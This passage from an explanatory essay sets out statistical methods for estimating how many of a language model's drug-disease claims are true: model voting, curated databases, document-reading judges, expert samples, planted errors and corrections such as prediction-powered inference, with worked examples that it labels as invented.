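Here s is the probability that a model, when wrong, gives the most attractive wrong answer. Suppose that all four models are wrong on the same 20% of the questions. If s is 0.3, they agree on that answer for 0.2 × 0.3⁴, or about 0.2%, of the questions. If s is 0.9, the figure is 13%, even though the models are just as accurate.

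The measured rates vary in this way:

| Set of questions | Questions on which all four models gave the same wrong answer | Accuracy when all four agreed |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 0% | 100% |
| MATH-500, mathematics problems | 0.4% | 99.5% |
| GPQA, graduate science | 3.0% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro, general knowledge with ten options | 14.3% | 70.2% |

A user could reasonably trust a unanimous answer to a mathematics problem but not to a general knowledge question. Liu found that when models made the same error on a science question, they had often followed the same textbook habit, such as reporting a quantity in its usual unit when the question required another.

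How well voting appears to work also depends on what it is compared with. Liu mostly compares the vote with other ways of choosing among one model's solutions, whereas the studies of judges and Colombian law compare it with the best voter. A vote can beat those other methods and still do worse than the best voter. Liu acknowledges that a vote doesn't beat the strongest member when the models differ greatly in ability, because several weak models can outvote a strong one. In the Colombian law test, individual scores ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%.

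A vote among models can beat its best voter even when the voters' errors are correlated. The 21 judges in *SynthAVE* did better together than any one of them alone, though their votes were equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones. A few different patterns of error can be enough if the judges correct each other on the right items.

### What voting could do for medical claims

Medical associations resemble the multiple-choice questions more than the mathematics problems. A yes-or-no question, such as whether carbamazepine treats breast cancer, is the extreme case. It has only one wrong answer, so all the models that get it wrong agree, and s in the formula is 1. An open question, such as which drugs doctors use to treat breast cancer, has more possible wrong answers, so models that guess are less likely to agree. If one model names carbamazepine and six others name established cancer drugs,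 the odd answer is worth checking.

Misconceptions that many models share would still pass this check, so an outdated treatment could win all seven votes. A new treatment that only one model has learned about would lose the vote, although that model is right.

Researchers can improve on a majority vote if they know the correct answers to some of the questions. Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, asked three small open models questions on mathematics, science, everyday reasoning and common misconceptions. Kallem then trained a separate program on 3,200 questions with known answers to predict which response to trust, using features such as how similar the responses were and each model's record on the subject. On 800 new questions, the program was 8.1 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote and 4.6 points more accurate than the best single model. The majority vote was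 therefore about 3.5 points less accurate than the best single model.

Kohli tried two standard ways of giving better judges more weight, and they recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even with access to the correct labels. Those methods used only the votes, while Kallem's program also had the text of the responses and the models' stated confidence. The tasks differed too, so it is unclear which result would hold for medicine.

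A small set of known answers would settle the main uncertainty about the symptom vote. An expert could choose the right ontology term, or "none", for 200 phrases from the majority group and 200 from the minority group without seeing the models' choices. If the majority were right on 95% of its phrases and the minority on 65%, researchers could accept the first group for most purposes and have a person check the second. If the majority were right on only 80%, more than 1,500 of the 7,685 "verified" symptoms would have the wrong name.

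## Checks that can detect a false claim

A check can detect false claims only if false claims are less likely to pass it than true ones, so its result has to depend on something other than the tested model. It can use regulators' records, published trials, expert judgement or measurements on patients, but each of these has gaps and errors.

### Curated databases

The most direct reference for a claim about a drug is a list of its approved uses, but even large databases can lack one. *Drug-disease networks and drug repurposing* reports that DrugBank, an index of more than 15,000 drugs, has no concise list of the conditions each drug treats, so the researchers had to combine several sources. DeLuca, Matentzoglu and colleagues (2025), in *Medicines, Diseases, Indications, and Contraindications (MeDIC)*, built such a list from official documents. It contains the uses that regulators in the United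 States, Europe and Japan have approved, as well as contraindications, the conditions in which doctors should not use a drug.

Contraindications can be evidence against a claim. The co-occurrence rule accepts the pair carbamazepine and bone marrow depression, but a list of contraindications would flag a claim that the drug treats the condition.

A pair's absence from the list is much weaker evidence. DeLuca and colleagues cite an estimate that 20% to 32% of US prescriptions are for uses the Food and Drug Administration has not approved, and some of those uses are standard practice. So a claim that appears in neither part of the database remains unresolved.

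MeDIC also depends partly on ChatGPT. DeLuca and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the links between drug names and standard identifiers, which raised accuracy from 88% to 97% in a sample of 400 names. They used GPT-4o-mini to add details about diseases, including whether a treatment is known. The approvals come from regulators, so MeDIC depends on ChatGPT much less than simulated abstracts do. Still, anyone testing these models should ignore the treatment labels and compare a sample of pairs with the original documents.

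In *Benchmarking large language models for genomic knowledge with GeneTuring*, Shang, Liao and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,600 questions about genes with answers from curated sources and scored 48,000 responses by hand. One task was to convert a gene's Ensembl database identifier into its usual symbol. GPT-4o got 99% of these wrong without web access and 99% right with it. Newer models may do better unaided.

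Symptoms are harder to check this way. The Human Phenotype Ontology links diseases to symptoms, but it mainly covers rare diseases. It is also unclear how common a symptom must be to count. For example, many people have headaches whether or not they have high blood pressure. Researchers need to set a rule for such cases before they see the model's claims.

### Documents read for the stated relation

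A reader can settle some of the claims that a database leaves open by checking whether published documents state the relation, not just whether they mention both terms. This check is difficult to automate. *BioTriplex* tested whether models could identify which of 21 relations a text states between a gene and a disease. It scored them by F1, which combines the share of reported relations that are correct with the share of real ones found and has a maximum of 1. A small model trained for the task scored 0.63, while the best model working from five examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 0.54. Deciding whether a drug treats a disease involves fewer options and may be easier. Researchers could test newer models on the collection of 406 full articles on congenital heart disease assembled in *Benchmarking commercial large language models for gene–disease–phenotype extraction* (Yin, Leung and colleagues,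 2026).

A reader also needs more than two verdicts to choose from. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026) labels each claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. If the case notes and model answer don't settle a claim, a program retrieves 20 passages from a collection of 346,691 medical texts that the tested systems could not access, and a separate language model judges them. But the final score counts any claim that is still unsettled as a fabrication. A study of ChatGPT's associations should keep "unverifiable" as its own category, because this scoring would count true but obscure claims as fabrications.

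The choice of reader can change the result greatly. In *FActBench* (Afzal, Vladika and Matthes, 2025), people with medical backgrounds judged a set of open-ended medical answers to be 63% correct on average. A prompted language model rated them 88% correct, and a smaller model trained to judge whether one text follows from another rated them 32% correct. Accepting only the facts that both models supported gave 31%. On summaries of research papers, the same combined rule gave 83%, close to the experts' 84%. The experts read only 20 texts of each type, but the difference between the two types is a good reason to test a reader on the kind of claim it will check. ChatGPT's lists resemble the open-ended answers more than the summaries.

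Wording can also mislead a program that checks claims. Ramprasad and Wallace raised the scores of several automatic methods by adding sentences with no real content. Even a program that reads perfectly will repeat errors in the literature. If a small trial reports a benefit that larger trials fail to confirm, a program that finds only the small trial will accept the claim that the benefit exists.

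### Expert judgement

An expert can weigh conflicting trials and recognize an established use that regulators never approved. For *PathGeneLink* (2026), a clinician reviewed 379 proposed links between genes and features visible in tissue under a microscope, and accepted 102. A language model that judged the same links directly missed more than half of those 102, and only 49% of the links it accepted were among them. A system that combined evidence about the genes with assumptions reviewed by a clinician found 83% of the 102, and 77% of the links it accepted were among them.

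With only one clinician, we can't tell how many of the remaining disagreements were the system's mistakes. Afzal and colleagues had two people judge each text, and the two judges' agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some disagreement is therefore normal, and a third expert can settle those cases. A written definition of "treats" also helps, since two doctors who know the same trials may disagree about whether weak evidence is enough to say a drug treats a disease.

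Experts should also label claims without seeing the automatic judge's verdict, because seeing it makes them more likely to agree with it. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the verdict.

### Measurements and later discoveries

Some claims can be compared directly with measurements. In *Comparing Observational Exposure-Phenotype Correlations With Large Language Model Predictions*, Patel, Manrai and colleagues used a US health survey of 80,000 adults to calculate 115,056 correlations between exposures, such as chemicals and foods, and phenotypes, which are a person's measurable traits. They then asked a model to predict the direction and size of 1,500 of these correlations. A third of the 1,500 passed a strict test of statistical significance, a third passed only a weaker test, and a third passed neither. The abstract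 names GPT-4o in its objective but o1 in its methods, so it is unclear which model made the predictions.

| Correlations | Predictions with the right direction | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The model rated its evidence as high | 73% | 0.49 |
| Passed the strict test | 65% | 0.25 |
| Passed only the weaker test | 43% | 0.09 |
| Borderline, apparently those that passed neither test | 12% | about 0 |

Guessing between "positive" and "negative" would be right about half the time, so the scoring presumably allowed other answers, such as "no relation". The kappa values, which correct for chance and are easier to compare, show that the model did moderately well on correlations it was confident about and no better than chance on the weakest. But it was confident about only 23, so the true rate for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 87%.

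Patel and colleagues also ran the comparison on nonsense data, where the model did no better than chance. They could not verify 41% of the references the model cited.

Survey data are less suitable for checking claims about treatment. People with diabetes take insulin, so insulin use correlates with high blood sugar even though insulin lowers it. A program that compared only the direction of the correlation would mark a true claim as false. Randomized trials avoid this problem because they assign the drug at random.

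Another option is to use facts established after the model's training ended. A researcher could ask the model whether a drug in a current trial will do better than a placebo, save the answer and wait for the result, which the model cannot have memorized. But this tests prediction more than recall, and a wrong forecast isn't a hallucination. The score also needs a baseline, because if 60% of such trials succeed, a model that always predicts success will be right 60% of the time.

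Approval dates can also mislead, because a drug's 2026 approval may rest on a trial published in 2024, which the model could have read. Most of ChatGPT's associations concern long-established drugs and diseases, so there may be no later discovery to test them against.

### Planted errors

To find out how often a check passes false claims, researchers can add claims they know to be false, run the check without marking them, and report how many pass. If 160 of 200 of these claims pass, the check accepts about 80% of false claims of that kind.

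Most of the random pairs in the shuffled-pair control are easy to reject, and a few may be true. Planted errors can be much harder to reject. For example, a researcher could pair a drug with a condition for which it is contraindicated, or a breast cancer drug with a lung cancer it does not treat. Researchers can also alter the documents. For *MiniCheck*, researchers had GPT-4 write documents in which a fact followed only from two sentences together, then made versions without one of them. If a reader still accepts the claim when that sentence is missing, it is relying on something other than the evidence.

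The same idea works on the tested model itself. *SciHorizon-GENE* (2026) includes multiple-choice questions about genes in which no substantive option is correct, and counts choosing a substantive option as a hallucination.

Researchers also need to include true claims in the test, since a check that rejects everything would catch every error. They should report results separately for each type of error, because a check might catch nearly all random pairs and miss most contraindications.

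Planted errors can still make a check look better than it is. If a researcher invents the claim that insulin treats nosebleeds, ChatGPT is unlikely to pair the two in its simulated abstracts, so the test would appear to reject false claims well. But ChatGPT's own false claims may be much more likely to appear in those abstracts. The planted set should therefore include false claims that experts have found in lists written by the tested model.

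### Correcting a pass rate

Once researchers know how often true and false claims pass, they can estimate the share of true claims on a list. The observed pass rate combines both groups:

pass rate = true share × pass rate of true claims + false share × pass rate of false claims

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (pass rate − pass rate of false claims) ÷ (pass rate of true claims − pass rate of false claims)

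Suppose that 95% of true claims pass, 80% of false claims pass, and 90% of all claims pass. The share of claims that are true is then (0.90 − 0.80) ÷ (0.95 − 0.80), or about 67%. In a list of 1,000 claims, about 667 would be true and 333 false. About 633 of the true claims and 267 of the false ones would pass, 900 in all.

The 90% resembles the result of the PubMed check for drugs, but the other two rates are invented, because Hamed and colleagues did not measure them. The answer depends heavily on those rates. The table keeps the overall pass rate at 90% and the rate for true claims at 95%:

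| False claims that pass | Estimated share of true claims |
|---|---|
| 70% | 80% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 80% | 67% |
| 85% | 50% |
| 89% | 17% |

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to language models that judge answers, with a margin of error that includes the uncertainty in all three rates. If a researcher measured the 95% and 80% on 100 true and 100 false claims, the estimate for a list of 2,625 would be 67%, plus or minus about 27 percentage points. With 1,000 of each, the margin would still be about 11 points.

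The margin is so wide because the correction divides by the difference between the two pass rates, 0.15, and so magnifies every error in the numerator almost sevenfold. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends reporting this difference, known as Youden's J, before relying on a corrected result.

A more accurate check magnifies errors much less. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar. On 164 labeled pairs, it recognized 87% of the similar ones and wrongly accepted 3% of the others. The correction divides by the difference between these rates, 0.84, so it barely magnifies errors. The researchers then applied it to 65,704 pairs, assuming the error rates were the same throughout.

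With too few labels, the formula can give impossible answers. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one of the error rates came from only three labels in one dataset, and three of the four corrected results fell below zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a checker that reported no faults in a set where people confirmed 23. No correction could recover those 23, because the formula had no reported faults to use.

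Comparing models is riskier still. Fiedler had Mistral Large judge two models' answers to biology questions. The judge's Youden's J was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. In that subject, using the judge's error rates on one model to correct the results for both led to a confident conclusion in the wrong direction.

The same could happen with ChatGPT models. Suppose that 67% of the claims from both an older and a newer model are true, but the newer model's false claims are more plausible, so 85% of them pass instead of 80%. If a researcher used the older model's pass rates to estimate the accuracy of both, the newer one would appear to be 78% accurate. Each model therefore needs its own set of labelled claims.

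### A small expert sample

It is often simpler to have experts label a random sample of the claims. If they find that 160 of 200 are true, the estimate for the whole list is 80%, with a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200) = 0.055, or 5.5 percentage points

Labeling about 200 claims at five minutes each would take one expert about 17 hours. The sample must be random, because if the experts chose familiar diseases, the result would apply only to those. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many labels.

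Prediction-powered inference combines such a sample with the results of an automatic check on the rest of the list. Suppose the experts judge 80% of the sample to be true, but the check passes only 73% of it. The check's pass rate is 7 points too low in the sample, so the researcher adds 7 points to its pass rate on the other claims. If that rate is 70%, the estimate becomes 77%. This is lower than the experts' 80% because the sample happened to contain a larger share of claims that pass the check than the rest of the list does.

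A more flexible version controls how much the automatic results count:

estimate = expert rate + λ × (pass rate on the other claims − pass rate on the sample)

With λ = 1, the example gives 77%. With λ = 0, it leaves out the check and gives the experts' 80%. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the automatic score is biased. A bad check can't systematically push the estimate up or down, but it does little to reduce the margin.

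The table shows how much different checks would help, given 200 expert labels and a list of 2,625 claims, 80% of them true. It uses the best λ for each check. The rates for simulated abstracts come from the earlier invented example, in which a match was modest evidence of truth.

| Automatic check | True claims that pass | False claims that pass | Margin of error | Worth this many expert labels |
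|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | ±5.5 points | 200 |
| Match in simulated abstracts | 58% | 42% | ±5.5 points | 203 |
| Weak external check | 95% | 80% | ±5.4 points | 210 |
| Strong external check | 95% | 5% | ±3.2 points | 620 |

In the invented example, generating thousands of abstracts would save the experts three labels.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference gives a smaller margin of error than the correction with error rates when samples are large. But Lee and colleagues show that the correction can stay unbiased even if the share of true claims differs between the labelled claims and the list, as long as the pass rates for true claims and for false claims are the same in both. The correction can therefore use planted errors, while prediction-powered inference needs a random sample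 of the real claims.

### The ChatGPT study redesigned

A new version of the study could use these methods on the 2,625 disease-drug associations:

1. Before looking at the claims, the researchers define "treats". They decide, for example, that an unapproved use counts if a recognized treatment guideline recommends it.
2. A program looks up every pair in MeDIC, including synonyms for both names.
3. For pairs that are not approved uses, a program retrieves abstracts and a language model from another company decides whether they support the claim, contradict it or leave it open.
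4. The researchers test this reader on 200 planted errors, half of them contraindications and half drugs for similar diseases. They leave the database out of this test, since it would catch the contraindications by itself.
5. Two experts label a random sample of 300 claims without seeing the automatic results. A third settles disagreements.

To choose the 300, the researchers could divide the list by automatic result and sample each group in proportion to its size. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, found this simple method hard to improve on. With ten groups, adding the best score-based correction lowered the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5% in their main tests. Giving more labels to some groups sometimes helped, but it could make the estimate worse when the automatic scores were confident and people's judgements still varied.

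The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Automatic result | Claims | Experts label | Experts find true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved use in the database | 1,050 | 120 | 117 |
| Supported only by documents | 525 | 60 | 42 |
| Contraindicated or without support | 1,050 | 120 | 24 |
| Total | 2,625 | 300 | 183 |

An estimated 61% of the claims are true, with a margin of error of just under 4 points. A simple random sample of 300 claims would have a margin of 5.5 points, and getting it under 4 would take more than 600 labels. The experts accepted a fifth of the claims in the last group, so a claim can't be counted as false just because it is absent from the references.

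The main sample would take the experts 50 hours at five minutes per claim. If they disagreed on a tenth of the claims, the third expert would need another 2.5 hours. Confirming the 100 planted errors that aren't contraindications would add about eight hours. By comparison, one expert would need about 219 hours to read the whole list once.

The published result should include the estimated share of claims that are true and its margin of error, the number of unresolved claims, how often the experts disagreed, and the reader's pass rate for each type of planted error.

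Simulated abstracts could still be used in this study to measure whether a model makes the same claims in lists and in prose. The prompt should name a disease from the list and ask for an abstract about its drug treatment, without naming the drug. If the list covered 500 diseases, ten abstracts for each would total 5,000, which Hamed and Rocha expect to take at least 16.5 hours to generate. The program should count every abstract that presents the drug as a treatment. The researchers should also add the shuffled-pair control and report coverage for several numbers of abstracts.

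The expert labels would then also show, without a separate sample, whether the claims this model repeats are true more often than the rest.

The abstracts could also help experts decide what to read next. If ChatGPT repeats a claim in prose but neither the database nor the documents support it, the claim may be a true but unapproved use, or an error that the model keeps making. One expert could read 150 such claims in 12.5 hours. The researchers should leave the expert's labels for these claims out of their estimate of the share of claims that are true, because they chose these claims for being suspicious.
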